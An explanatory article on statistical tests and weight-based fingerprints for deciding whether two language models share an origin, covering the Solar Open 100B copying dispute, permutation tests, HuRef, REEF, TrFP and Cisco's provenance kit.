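# Independence tests for language models: how to tell whether two models share an origin

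## What it means for two language models to be independent

An independence test for language models is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two models have separate origins or a shared one. If they share an origin, one may have been made by altering the other, or both may come from a common ancestor. Most tests compare the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Some compare intermediate values that the models compute, and a few need only the models' outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) puts the problem in statistical form, motivated by concerns about liability and intellectual property. An auditor may want to trace where a model came from, and a developer may want to enforce a licence.

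The question of independence usually arises when a developer claims to have trained a model from scratch and someone else, such as a licensor or a ministry paying for the work, has to check. Documentation is often no help. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, have no documented parentage, and nobody verifies the optional field where an uploader can name a base model.

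South Korea had such a case in January 2026. The company Upstage had released Solar Open 100B, the first model from a government programme for home-grown AI. According to Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*, the company had taken a "from-scratch" approach, from data building to training. On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another start-up, argued on GitHub that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reported that his evidence was a 96.8% similarity between one small group of weights in the two models. Upstage denied the charge and held a verification meeting in Seoul, and Ko apologised for not having checked rigorously.

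*토종이냐 혼종이냐…국산 AI 모델 '갑론을박'*, by the Korean journalist 임, describes two more disputes in the same programme. Naver Cloud admitted that one of its models used a vision encoder (the component that processes images) from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but said that this was not a core part. Critics of SK Telecom pointed out that some settings of its A.X K1 resembled those of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3; the company replied that the structure was its own. An independence test can detect copied weights, in a whole model or in one component. It cannot detect copied settings, because a developer can adopt another model's design without copying its weights.

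### Weights, starting values and the feed-forward layer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. The architecture fixes the form of the calculation, and the weights are the numbers used in it. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose weights are published), has about eight billion weights. Before training, a program fills the weights with random starting values generated from a single number called a seed, and a different seed gives different starting values. Training then changes the weights in many small steps, each intended to improve the model's predictions on a batch of text. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the finished weights of an existing model.

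Most of the models in what follows are Transformers. A Transformer represents each token as a list of *d* numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Every block contains a self-attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position by itself. Many tests look mainly at the feed-forward layer. In the Llama models and many others it has three matrices, the gate matrix G, the up matrix U and the down matrix D, and for an input list *x* its output is

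D(σ(G*x*) ⊙ U*x*).

G and U each turn the *d* numbers of *x* into *h* new ones. The activation function σ, a fixed curve, transforms each number in G*x*. The sign ⊙ means multiplying position by position, which gives *h* products, and D turns these back into *d* numbers. Each of the *h* positions is a hidden unit, made up of one row of G, the matching row of U and the matching column of D. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks, with *d* = 4,096 and *h* = 14,336.

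### Same model, same origin, same behaviour

People who argue about provenance often confuse three questions: whether two models are identical or nearly identical, whether they share an origin, and whether they behave alike.

Near-identity is a much narrower relation than shared origin. If two files contain the same weights, or the same weights after rounding, a direct comparison will usually show it. But a developer can fine-tune a model on hundreds of billions more tokens, remove a third of its layers and release it under another name, and the resulting model still descends from the original weights.

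The similarity of two models' behaviour does not reliably show whether they share an origin. Zhu and colleagues measured how far the next-token predictions of Llama 2 7B diverge from those of other models with the same architecture. Code Llama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, diverged more than the first-generation Llama 7B and Amber did, though both of those have separate origins. A threshold on this measure that identified Code Llama as related to Llama 2 would also have wrongly identified the other two as related.

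Models with separate origins can also become similar. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds over the course of training. After an initial phase, the predictions sharply converged and then sharply diverged, before slowly converging again later in training. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. Much of the similarity between two large, well-trained models may therefore come from the text they were trained on.

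Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student need not inherit any of the teacher's weights, so the two can behave alike even when their weights have separate origins. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a score computed from weights alone and tests it on GPT-2 and simpler networks. Every altered descendant (fine-tuned, pruned, or stored at lower precision) scored higher than every independent or distilled model. The result comes from the paper's own benchmarks and from pairs with compatible architectures, but it shows that shared weights can be measured separately from similar behaviour.

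### The definition

Zhu and colleagues write θ1 and θ2 for the complete weights of the two models and state the hypothesis under test as

H0: θ1 ⊥ θ2,

where ⊥ means that the two are statistically independent: knowledge of one gives no information about the other. For this to mean anything, something about the models must be random, and the authors let only the starting values count. Everything else goes into the training procedure, which they treat as a fixed function A. That includes the choice of data, the order in which the data arrive, all design decisions and even the randomness used during training. If θ1⁰ and θ2⁰ are the starting values, the finished models are θ1 = A1(θ1⁰) and θ2 = A2(θ2⁰). When the starting values are independent draws, the finished weights are independent too, since applying a fixed function to each of two independent quantities cannot create a link between them.

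This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of independence. Two models trained by one team on the same data with the same code would count as independent as long as the team drew new starting values for the second. The definition is still reasonable for a test of copying, because much of the field shares data and methods, but two developers will practically never draw the same billions of random numbers by accident. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also reports that traces of the starting values survive training on about 10 billion tokens.

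*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two settings. In the first, the models had different starting values and saw the same data in the same order, so they are independent under the definition. In the second, they shared their starting values and saw the data in different orders, so they are dependent. Yet the models' behaviour converged in both settings as training on the shared data continued, up to a trillion tokens.

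### Hard cases

The table applies the definition to relationships that come up in practice.

| Relationship | Independent? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds, same data and architecture | Yes | Two runs of the OLMo 7B architecture |
| Same starting values, different data or data order | No | Two runs from one seed |
| A fine-tune and its base | No | Vicuna 7B v1.5 and Llama 2 7B |
| Two fine-tunes of one base | No | Vicuna 7B v1.5 and Orca 2 7B |
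| A pruned model and its source | No | Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| A model with some borrowed layers, and the lender | No, though some components may be | StripedHyena-Nous 7B and Mistral 7B |
| A merge and any one of its parents | No | A weighted average of two fine-tunes |
| A distilled model with fresh starting values, and its teacher | Yes | A new model trained on another's answers |
| A distilled model that began from the teacher's weights | No | DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 |

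Pruning means cutting parts out of a model. Meta reported that it had pruned Llama 3.2 3B from Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model has 28 blocks instead of 32, and 8,192 hidden units per block instead of 14,336. A pruned model is usually trained further, but the weights it starts from came from the larger model, so the two are dependent.

A single copied component makes two models dependent, but that label can overstate how much was copied when developers trained most of a model themselves. Zhu and colleagues therefore also test components separately, which they call localized testing. In StripedHyena-Nous 7B, whose developers took some layers from Mistral 7B, they inferred that the embedding layer (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) and some attention matrices were probably shared. For Naver Cloud's vision encoder, the same approach would mean testing the encoder and the language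 part separately. The rules of a national programme would then determine whether a borrowed encoder disqualifies a model.

A merge combines the weights of several models into one. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that every mainstream merging method is linear or nearly linear within each weight matrix, so each merged matrix is roughly a weighted sum of the parents' matrices. In one published merge, they recovered the mixing proportions to within 0.011. A merged model depends on all of its parents, even if the parents are independent of one another. So if A is related to C and C is related to B, A and B may still be independent.

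Knowing that one model was distilled from another isn't enough to tell whether the two are independent. We also need to know how the student's weights were initialized, because a distilled model can be trained from scratch or start from the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues list DistilGPT-2 as dependent on GPT-2, and their test found strong evidence of this, but the classification fits their definition only if DistilGPT-2 started from weights taken from GPT-2.

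A finding of dependence also doesn't show how two models are related. Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation that their tests do not distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. Code Llama is a fine-tune of Llama 2, and Llemma, a model for mathematics, is a further fine-tune of Code Llama. The tests find every pair among the three dependent, but they don't show which model came from which. If two companies accuse each other of copying, a positive result shows that their models are related, but the companies need other evidence, such as release dates or training records, to learn who copied whom or whether both started from a third model.

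### Reordering hidden units

A model's weights can change completely while its behaviour stays exactly the same. For example, a feed-forward layer could have *d* = 2, three hidden units, *a*, *b* and *c*, and an activation function σ that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Hidden unit | Row of G | Row of U | Column of D | Place in original file | Place in reordered file |
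|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| *b* | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| *c* | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 | 1 |

For the input *x* = (1, 2), unit *a* has gate value 1 and up value 2, with product 2. Unit *b* gives 2 × 3 = 6 and unit *c* gives 3 × 1 = 3. The down matrix multiplies each product by the unit's column and adds up the results:

2(1, 0) + 6(0, 1) + 3(1, −1) = (5, 3).

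In the reordered file, the units appear in the order *c*, *a*, *b*. Every row of G and U and every column of D now differs from the one previously in that position, so comparing the two files position by position finds no matches. The output is still (5, 3) because the layer adds the same three terms in a different order, and the outputs for all other inputs are unchanged for the same reason. However, the three parts of each unit must move together. If only the rows of G are reordered, the gate values are paired with the wrong up values and the output becomes (8, 1).

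Three units allow six orders. With 14,336 units, the number of orders has more than 53,000 digits, and each block can be reordered separately. Doubling every entry of U and halving every entry of D also preserves the output, and Zhu and colleagues describe other such changes, including rotations of the attention matrices that cancel out within the calculation. Someone who copies a model can use these output-preserving rearrangements to disguise it with little effort. They are also useful for detecting copies, since a permutation test can shuffle a model's hidden units to estimate how similar two models would look if they were unrelated.

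Reordering also helps justify treating a distilled student as independent of its teacher. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, which depend on the teacher's weights, so strictly speaking the student's weights are not independent of the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the training data as fixed. A better defence is that reordering the teacher's hidden units changes neither its outputs nor anything else the student learns from. A student with fresh starting values therefore contains no information about the order of the teacher's hidden units, which is what a permutation test examines.

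### Reading a test result

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the tester may reject, which here is that the two models are independent. The tester computes a test statistic from the pair, such as a similarity score, and converts it into a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the models are independent. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, the tester rejects independence. A p-value of 0.01 means that independent pairs would produce a result at least this extreme 1% of the time, not that there is a 1% chance that the models are independent.

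A false positive is a rejection when the models are independent, which in a dispute over copying means a wrongful accusation. Zhu and colleagues note that when p-values are exact, the threshold sets the false positive rate. They trained two models with the OLMo 7B architecture on the same data from different starting values and compared them at four points in training with four different measures. The sixteen results ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. At a threshold of 0.05, one of them would have been a false positive, about as many as chance should produce. That result, 0.027, came from a test whose output behaves like a p-value but has not been proven to be one. The same threshold applied to the 141 independent pairs among their 21 Llama-type models would produce about seven false positives.

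Power is the probability that a test detects a dependence that exists. A stricter threshold normally reduces power, but undisguised models can be tested at very strict thresholds with little loss. For all 69 dependent pairs in that collection, two of the tests gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Either test would still detect every pair at a threshold of one in a billion.

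But if someone reorders the hidden units of a copied model to disguise it, a test that relies on their order loses its power to detect the copying and will probably return an unremarkable p-value. A high p-value therefore doesn't prove that a developer trained a model from scratch. In the first block of StripedHyena-Nous 7B, the comparison with Mistral 7B gave about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the attention query matrix, 0.517 for the gate matrix and 0.716 for the up matrix. The first p-value is overwhelming evidence of a shared origin. The other two could result from either fresh training or copying and reordering the matrices.

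## Similarity scores between weights, and why they need a baseline

Many provenance tools return a similarity score instead of a p-value. They extract some feature of each model, compare the two and report a number, often between 0 and 1. If the number exceeds a threshold, the user calls the models related. A high score is evidence of a shared origin only if models with separate origins rarely score as high. Setting a threshold therefore requires a baseline, the range of scores that independent models get. The accusation against Upstage in January 2026 was based on a similarity that did exist, but the baseline used to judge it was badly wrong.

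### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

Upstage released Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025. According to Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), Reddit users soon claimed that it contained renamed GLM code, with traces of a component that Upstage had removed. The next day Ko Suk-hyun, who heads Sionic AI, made his accusation on LinkedIn and then published an analysis of the two models' normalization weights.

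A Transformer repeatedly rescales the list of *d* numbers for each token, to keep the values from growing or shrinking too much. After each rescaling it multiplies every number by a learned weight, and these are the normalization weights. Ko compared them by cosine similarity, which for two lists *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² · √Σ *b*ᵢ²).

The result is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 when the lists are perpendicular. Dong-A Ilbo reports Ko's figure as 0.989, KoreaTechDesk as 96.8%, and *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a later account by Ko's company, Sionic AI, as 0.99. Ko said that independent models with a similar structure should score about 0.38. He concluded that Solar's layers came directly from GLM's and that Upstage had retrained the other parts.

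At the verification meeting on 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE also reached 99% on the same measure. This baseline was the decisive one of his several arguments, because if models that nobody suspects of copying GLM score as high as Solar, the score is no evidence that Solar was copied from GLM.

His argument from size was weaker. According to ZDNet Korea's *솔라 독창성, 99.99%"…업스테이지, 데이터 공개로 도용 의혹 반박*, Upstage noted that the normalization weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model and presented this as a sign that the other 99.9996% was entirely different. But Ko's score covered only the normalization weights, so it gives no evidence that the rest differed. In a model with 100 billion weights, 0.0004% is also still about 400,000 numbers, more than enough to identify the model if they really matched.

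Kim also pointed to the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Solar has a vocabulary of 196,000 tokens and GLM has about 150,000. The two share only 41%, while Kim would expect at least 70% in models of one family. The low overlap at most suggests separate origins, since a developer can change the vocabulary of a copied model. The makers of Chinese-LLaMA-2, for example, expanded Llama 2's vocabulary while fine-tuning it. Digital Today reported that Upstage admitted reusing parts of an open-source codebase, which the licence allowed, and corrected its credit to the source. Reused code is not evidence of where the weights came from.

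Upstage's training records were a different kind of evidence. Kim showed saved checkpoints and a curve of the model's prediction error, which started high and fell gradually, as expected of a model trained from random starting values. Such records can directly support a claim of independence if they are genuine and belong to the released model.

### Why unrelated models scored 0.99

Developers fill most of a model's matrices with random starting values, but by convention they start every normalization weight at or near 1. Training usually moves these weights only moderately, so two independent models end up with normalization vectors that both resemble (1, 1, 1, …) and point in nearly the same direction.

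The lists *a* = (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and *b* = (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) vary in exactly opposite ways around their shared mean of 1.0, yet their cosine similarity is 2.98/3.02, or about 0.987. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's mean before taking the cosine. The lists become (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), and their correlation is −1.

The same thing happens with longer lists. Suppose that in both lists the standard deviation is *v* times the mean, and that the correlation between them is *r*. Then

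cos(*a*, *b*) = (1 + *rv*²) / (1 + *v*²).

If the weights' standard deviation is a tenth of their mean (*v* = 0.1), unrelated lists with *r* = 0 have a cosine of 0.990. Across the full range of *r*, from −1 to 1, the cosine only rises from 0.980 to 1. For unrelated lists to have a cosine of 0.38, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.3 times the mean, far more than is usual for normalization weights.

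Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, made the same point during the dispute and recommended Pearson correlation for normalization layers. Ko's company, Sionic AI, then repeated its analysis. Its revised version explains that the shared mean can dominate the cosine, so a score of 0.99 has to be compared with the scores of other pairs of models. After subtracting the means, the company found a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar and GLM, and about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT-3, which is known to derive from GLM. The comparison with Phi, an unrelated model, gave 0.99 before the subtraction and about 0.02 after it.

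The revised analysis was convincing because it compared Solar with a model known to be related and a model known to be unrelated, all measured in the same way. Solar's score was similar to the unrelated model's. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative, so 0.01 is no more than chance would produce.

The low correlation does not rule out every kind of copying. Someone can reorder the *d* numbers that pass between blocks and reorder every matrix that reads or writes them to match. The model's outputs stay the same, but the normalization weights change places and the correlation disappears. Upstage was accused only of ordinary fine-tuning, though, and the INTELLECT-3 comparison shows what correlation to expect in that case.

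Huawei had faced a similar charge in July 2025, when critics claimed that its Pangu model derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it. The critics had compared the standard deviations of the attention weights in each block. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that this fingerprint relies on the pattern of standard deviations staying highly stable through training. Stability explains why a derived model would resemble its parent, but it does not show that independent models differ. The pattern has only a few dozen numbers per type of matrix, one for each block, and models built with similar recipes may well have similar patterns. A high correlation between two models' patterns therefore needs to be compared, like the Solar score, with the correlations between known relatives and between unrelated models of similar design.

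### HuRef: products that survive reordering

Most weights outside the normalization layers are scattered around zero, so the shared-mean problem hardly affects them. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, treated a model's weights as one long vector and found that its direction barely changes after the main training has converged, even with fine-tuning or further training. When they trained a model further with a penalty that pushed the direction away from the original, the model deteriorated. The cosine similarity between two models' weights is therefore a reasonable first test, but it fails if someone reorders the hidden units.

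Their method, usually called HuRef, replaces the raw weights with products that do not depend on the order. The feed-forward layer provides a simple case. The product D*U* of the down and up matrices is a sum with one term for each hidden unit, namely the unit's column of D multiplied by its row of U. For the three-unit layer in the earlier example, the sum is

[2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 1] + [−1 1; 1 −1] = [1 1; 2 0],

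where a semicolon separates the rows. Listing the units as *c*, *a*, *b* only changes the order of addition. Doubling U and halving D has no effect either. In the attention part, the query and key matrices allow a similar product, because a reordering P applied to both cancels out:

(W_Q P)(W_K P)ᵀ = W_Q PPᵀ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

Multiplying such a product on both sides by the embeddings of a fixed set of tokens also cancels any reordering of the *d* numbers passed between blocks. HuRef defines three such invariant terms, and the score is the cosine between the two models' terms. Zeng and colleagues also feed the terms to an image generator that draws a dog, so people can see at a glance whether two models have the same base. They use the terms themselves for exact comparisons.

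Other researchers have since tested HuRef against their own methods. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized (stored at lower precision) and distilled versions. Related pairs had an average HuRef score of 0.933, and unrelated pairs averaged 0.003. At a threshold of 0.5, HuRef identified 92 of the 98 related pairs and wrongly flagged none of the 672 unrelated ones.

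Long fine-tuning lowers the score. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its descendants and found scores of 0.994 for Vicuna (370 million more training tokens), 0.463 for Chinese-LLaMA-2 (13 billion) and 0.016 for Llemma (700 billion). Versions of Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights scored between 0.29 and 0.57.

Many of these scores count as failures only because the threshold is 0.5. If unrelated pairs average 0.003, a score of 0.29 could be strong evidence of a shared origin. Whether Llemma's 0.016 is evidence depends on how much the scores of unrelated pairs vary. The permutation tests of Zhu and colleagues, which turn a raw distance between weights into a p-value, easily detected Llemma's link to Llama 2.

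### REEF: comparing internal representations

A fingerprint can also compare what two models compute from the same text. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) runs both models on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, and records each model's internal representation of the text at block 18, which is a list of numbers. These lists form a table X for one model and Y for the other, with one row per sample. The tables can have different numbers of columns, and column 7 of X need not correspond to column 7 of Y.

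REEF therefore compares the relationships between samples. The matrix K = XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of rows in X, which is large when the first model represents the two samples similarly. L = YYᵀ does the same for the second model. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) then measures how well the two matrices agree:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)),

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (*m* − 1)².

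Here *m* is the number of samples, tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and H subtracts the means. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures the dependence between two sets of measurements, not whether two models had separate starting values. CKA amounts to a cosine between two centred tables. Reordering the columns of X doesn't change CKA, since XP(XP)ᵀ = XXᵀ, and neither does multiplying the whole table by a constant.

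Zhang and colleagues compared other models with Llama 2 7B and reported an average similarity at block 18 of 0.997 for derived models and 0.222 for unrelated ones. Llemma scored 0.996 despite 700 billion tokens of further training, and pruned models scored at least 0.928. Their method, REEF, still identified Llama 2 after they removed 90% of its weights. They also tried fine-tuning a copy to move its representations away from the original's, but this made the model unusable.

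Two of their other results are harder to interpret. To test reordering, they permuted columns in the weights and representations of three models. REEF scored 1.0000 each time, but a rival method that compares only the models' outputs fell to 0.0000. A rearrangement that preserves outputs cannot change a score that depends only on outputs, so the rival method was not tested against the disguise a copier would use. HuRef also fell to 0.19 for Llama 2, but Tang and colleagues kept the models' function intact and measured 1.0000 for HuRef on both models they tried. Their test also supports REEF, which scored at least 0.9998.

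The other result concerns FuseLLM 7B, whose developers combined three models by training on their predictions. Zhang and colleagues count it as a success that REEF linked FuseLLM to all three: Llama 2 7B at 0.9996, OpenLLaMA 7B at 0.671 and MPT 7B at 0.620. A direct comparison of weights gave 0.9997 for Llama 2 and 0.019 for OpenLLaMA. FuseLLM evidently descends from Llama 2 and was trained on the outputs of the others. If independence is defined by starting values, a test should therefore have found FuseLLM and OpenLLaMA independent. REEF may have detected the effect of training on OpenLLaMA's predictions, but 0.67 might also be an ordinary score for unrelated models.

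### High scores from random data

Tang and colleagues examined that second possibility by computing CKA between two tables of unrelated random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. The score was 0.976. With so many columns, random rows are almost perpendicular to one another. Both tables of inner products therefore have large numbers on the diagonal, where each row is multiplied by itself, and small ones everywhere else. This shared pattern makes CKA high. For *n* rows and *d* columns of unrelated Gaussian numbers, CKA is roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*), which is 0.976 here. With 200 rows and 4,096 columns, the width of Llama 2 7B, it is still about 0.95. A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001.

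Correcting the formula did not solve the problem for real representations, which have much more structure than random numbers. Among seven pretrained models, none derived from another, every pair had a corrected score between 0.61 and 0.80. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights in these models with random values, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training had made the models more alike. Much of the similarity REEF measures may therefore come from the texts and tasks that large models have in common.

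In REEF's original setting, with 14 models from the same seven families, every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, which Tang and colleagues take as REEF's threshold. These pairs averaged 0.718, higher than FuseLLM's scores with OpenLLaMA and MPT. A higher threshold would help, but none would separate all related pairs from unrelated ones, because their scores overlapped. On the corrected measure, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B scored higher with Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

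These scores for unrelated models are far above the 0.222 that Zhang and colleagues reported. The two teams used different reference models, and small choices in preparing the data may also matter. For instance, *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which also tests REEF, first divides each column by its standard deviation so that a few very large values cannot dominate the result. It ranks possible parents for 22 suspect models instead of applying a fixed threshold, and it includes close relatives of the true parent among the wrong answers. REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. The ranking is therefore quite informative even where the threshold of 0.5 is useless, but it put the wrong model first in seven cases, which is too many errors to support an accusation that names one parent.

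Tang and colleagues and *Beyond QA Matching* both promote their own fingerprints, so neither is neutral. Papers also disagree on simple measures. Zhang and colleagues report a direct cosine of 0.025 between the weights of Llama 2 7B and its descendant WizardMath, while Tang and colleagues report 0.9996. The difference may come from how they aligned the weights. Zhang and colleagues flatten all matrices into vectors, so a single extra token in one model's vocabulary would shift every later number out of place. Tang and colleagues first match the corresponding parameters. A published score is hard to reuse as a baseline unless the paper also explains how the weights were aligned.

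### Refusal vectors and computational trajectories

Two fingerprints from 2026 measure narrower features of the internal representations. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) use how a model represents requests it has learned to refuse. They collected 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. For each block, they average the last token's representation over the harmful prompts, subtract the average over the harmless ones, and scale the difference to length 1. They then average these directions over the middle blocks and scale the result to length 1 again. The fingerprint is this single list of *d* numbers, and the score is the cosine between two models' fingerprints.

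Quantized models kept a similarity of at least 0.966 to their originals. Fine-tuned models scored between 0.68 and 0.93, and merged models between 0.67 and 0.79. Given a choice of six base families, the method assigned all 76 derived models to the right one. HuRef and REEF also made no mistakes on a smaller set of 48, so this kind of multiple-choice identification seems easy. The average similarity among eight independently trained models was below 0.01, and Xu and Sheng suggest that a threshold of 0.2 would reject unrelated models.

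Breaking a model's safety training and pruning its weights both weakened the fingerprint considerably. Models with broken safety training fell to about 0.5, and a pruned Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.29 to 0.34 against other descendants of the same model, close to the proposed threshold. DeepSeek's distilled 8B model scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against its unpruned relatives. DeepSeek made this model by training Llama 3.1 8B further on answers from a larger model, so it inherited Llama's weights and the score is evidence of a true relationship. Xu and Sheng instead explain the score by saying that distillation does not preserve the original parameters.

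Unrelated models score close to zero partly because position 7 in one model's list does not correspond to position 7 in another's. Reordering the *d* numbers throughout a copied model should therefore also bring its score close to zero, making the copy look unrelated. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they did not test attacks aimed at their fingerprint.

Tang and colleagues designed their own method, TrFP, to avoid both this weakness and REEF's high baseline. It follows the representation of a prompt's last token through the whole model. If **h**ₗ is the representation before a block and **h**ₗ₊₁ the one after it, the method calculates three numbers:

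- the size of the change relative to the input, ρₗ = ‖**h**ₗ₊₁ − **h**ₗ‖ / ‖**h**ₗ‖
- the difference between ρₗ and the value for the previous block
- the total distance from the start, ‖**h**ₗ₊₁ − **h**₀‖

Reordering a vector's entries does not change its length, written ‖ ‖. TrFP subtracts the average over all prompts at each depth, leaving how each prompt differs from that average. It scales the three numbers to comparable sizes, takes the cosine between the two models' values for each prompt, and averages the results over prompts and depths. The last row below shows its results with 200 prompts from ToxiGen, a set of texts about toxicity. The other rows show three older measures on the same families, all with a threshold of 0.5.

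| Measure | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cosine of weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| HuRef | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

The direct cosine could not handle the quantized models, so its row covers fewer pairs. TrFP also scored at least 0.999 for all six fine-tuned descendants of Llama 2, including Llemma, and at least 0.88 for the pruned ones. Its lowest scores for related models in these tests, about 0.80, came from comparing a merged model with its parents.

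TrFP's perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 672 unrelated pairs all come from seven model families. Seven families can form only 21 different pairings, and three of the seven are generations or sizes of Qwen. Versions of one model tend to score alike against versions of another, so the pairs provide far fewer than 672 independent trials. With about 21 independent trials and no errors, a false positive rate of 10% would still be possible.

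### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco released a practical tool in April 2026 that combines several measurements. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes two stages. The first reads the models' configuration files, which list such things as the number and width of the layers, without loading any weights. If the architecture specifications are identical, the kit classifies the models as related and stops. Otherwise it loads the weights and calculates five signals:

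| Signal | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | Geometric relationships between token embeddings |
| Embedding norm distribution | The sizes of the embeddings, which reflect how often words occurred in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The normalization weights |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies with depth |
| Weight-value cosine | A sample of weights from corresponding layers |

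The kit combines these into one score, leaving out any signal it cannot calculate for a given pair. It also compares tokenizers but leaves that comparison out of the score, because independent developers often use the same tokenizer. StableLM and Pythia, for example, share a tokenizer but no weights.

The first stage does not test independence. Two training runs with different seeds, or two companies that use the same published design, can have identical configuration files, and the kit would classify their models as related without examining their weights. This shortcut may suit a company that wants a quick inventory of its models, but an examiner in a dispute over copying would also have to compare the weights.

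Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, using a threshold of 0.70. The kit classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly, including all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantized models. It also correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Llama. The four errors involved extreme changes, such as rebuilding the vocabulary or distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers of half the width. If that small model started from fresh random weights, the kit's verdict of "unrelated" would be correct under the definition based on starting values, and the benchmark's label would be wrong.

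The published rates imply that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one of the 56 unrelated pairs, a false positive rate of about 2%. This rate matters more when the kit searches for a model's relatives in a database of about 150 base models than when it compares a single pair. If the same rate applied, searching for a model with no relatives in the database would still return about three false matches. The true rate may be lower, because Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs, but 56 unrelated pairs are too few to establish it.

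## Exact p-values from shuffled copies of a model

The baseline for a similarity score usually comes from other models, which someone has to choose. Zhu and colleagues instead build the baseline from one of the two models being compared. They shuffle its hidden units many times and check whether the order in the released file matches the other model better than the random orders do. If the models have separate origins, unit 7 of one should be no more similar to unit 7 of the other than to unit 5,000. Fine-tuning changes each unit's weights but not its position, so unit 7 of a fine-tuned copy still resembles unit 7 of the original.

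The method applies in the "constrained setting", where both models have the same architecture and nobody has rearranged the weights to mislead the test.

### The permutation test

The test needs a statistic φ(θ1, θ2) that is higher when the two sets of weights are more alike. The tester then does the following:

1. Compute φ for the two models as released.
2. Draw a random order for the hidden units in every block of model 1, and move each unit's rows of G and U and its column of D to the new place.
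3. Compute φ between this shuffled copy and model 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T copies.
5. Count the copies that score higher than the released model.

If *k* copies score higher, the p-value is

p = (1 + *k*) / (T + 1).

If three of 99 copies score higher than the released model, p is 4/100, or 0.04. If any copies tie with the released model, a random draw decides how many of them count as higher. Read literally, the published pseudocode returns a value one step lower (0.01 lower in this example), so a released model that beat every copy would get a p-value of 0. The theorem behind the test and the reported results both fit the formula above.

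### Why every rank is equally likely

This p-value is exact under two assumptions about model 1. First, reordering the model's hidden units must not change the distribution of its initial weights. Standard initialization methods satisfy this because they draw the weights of every unit in a layer in the same way.

Training must also commute with reordering. If we shuffle the units' starting values and then train, we must get the same model as if we had trained first and then shuffled the units in the same way. In symbols, A(π(θ⁰)) = π(A(θ⁰)) for every reordering π. Common training algorithms, such as SGD and Adam, satisfy this condition because they apply the same rule to every weight, whatever its position. Zhu and colleagues give a contrived example of a method that would violate it, in which unit 1 has a higher learning rate than unit 2.

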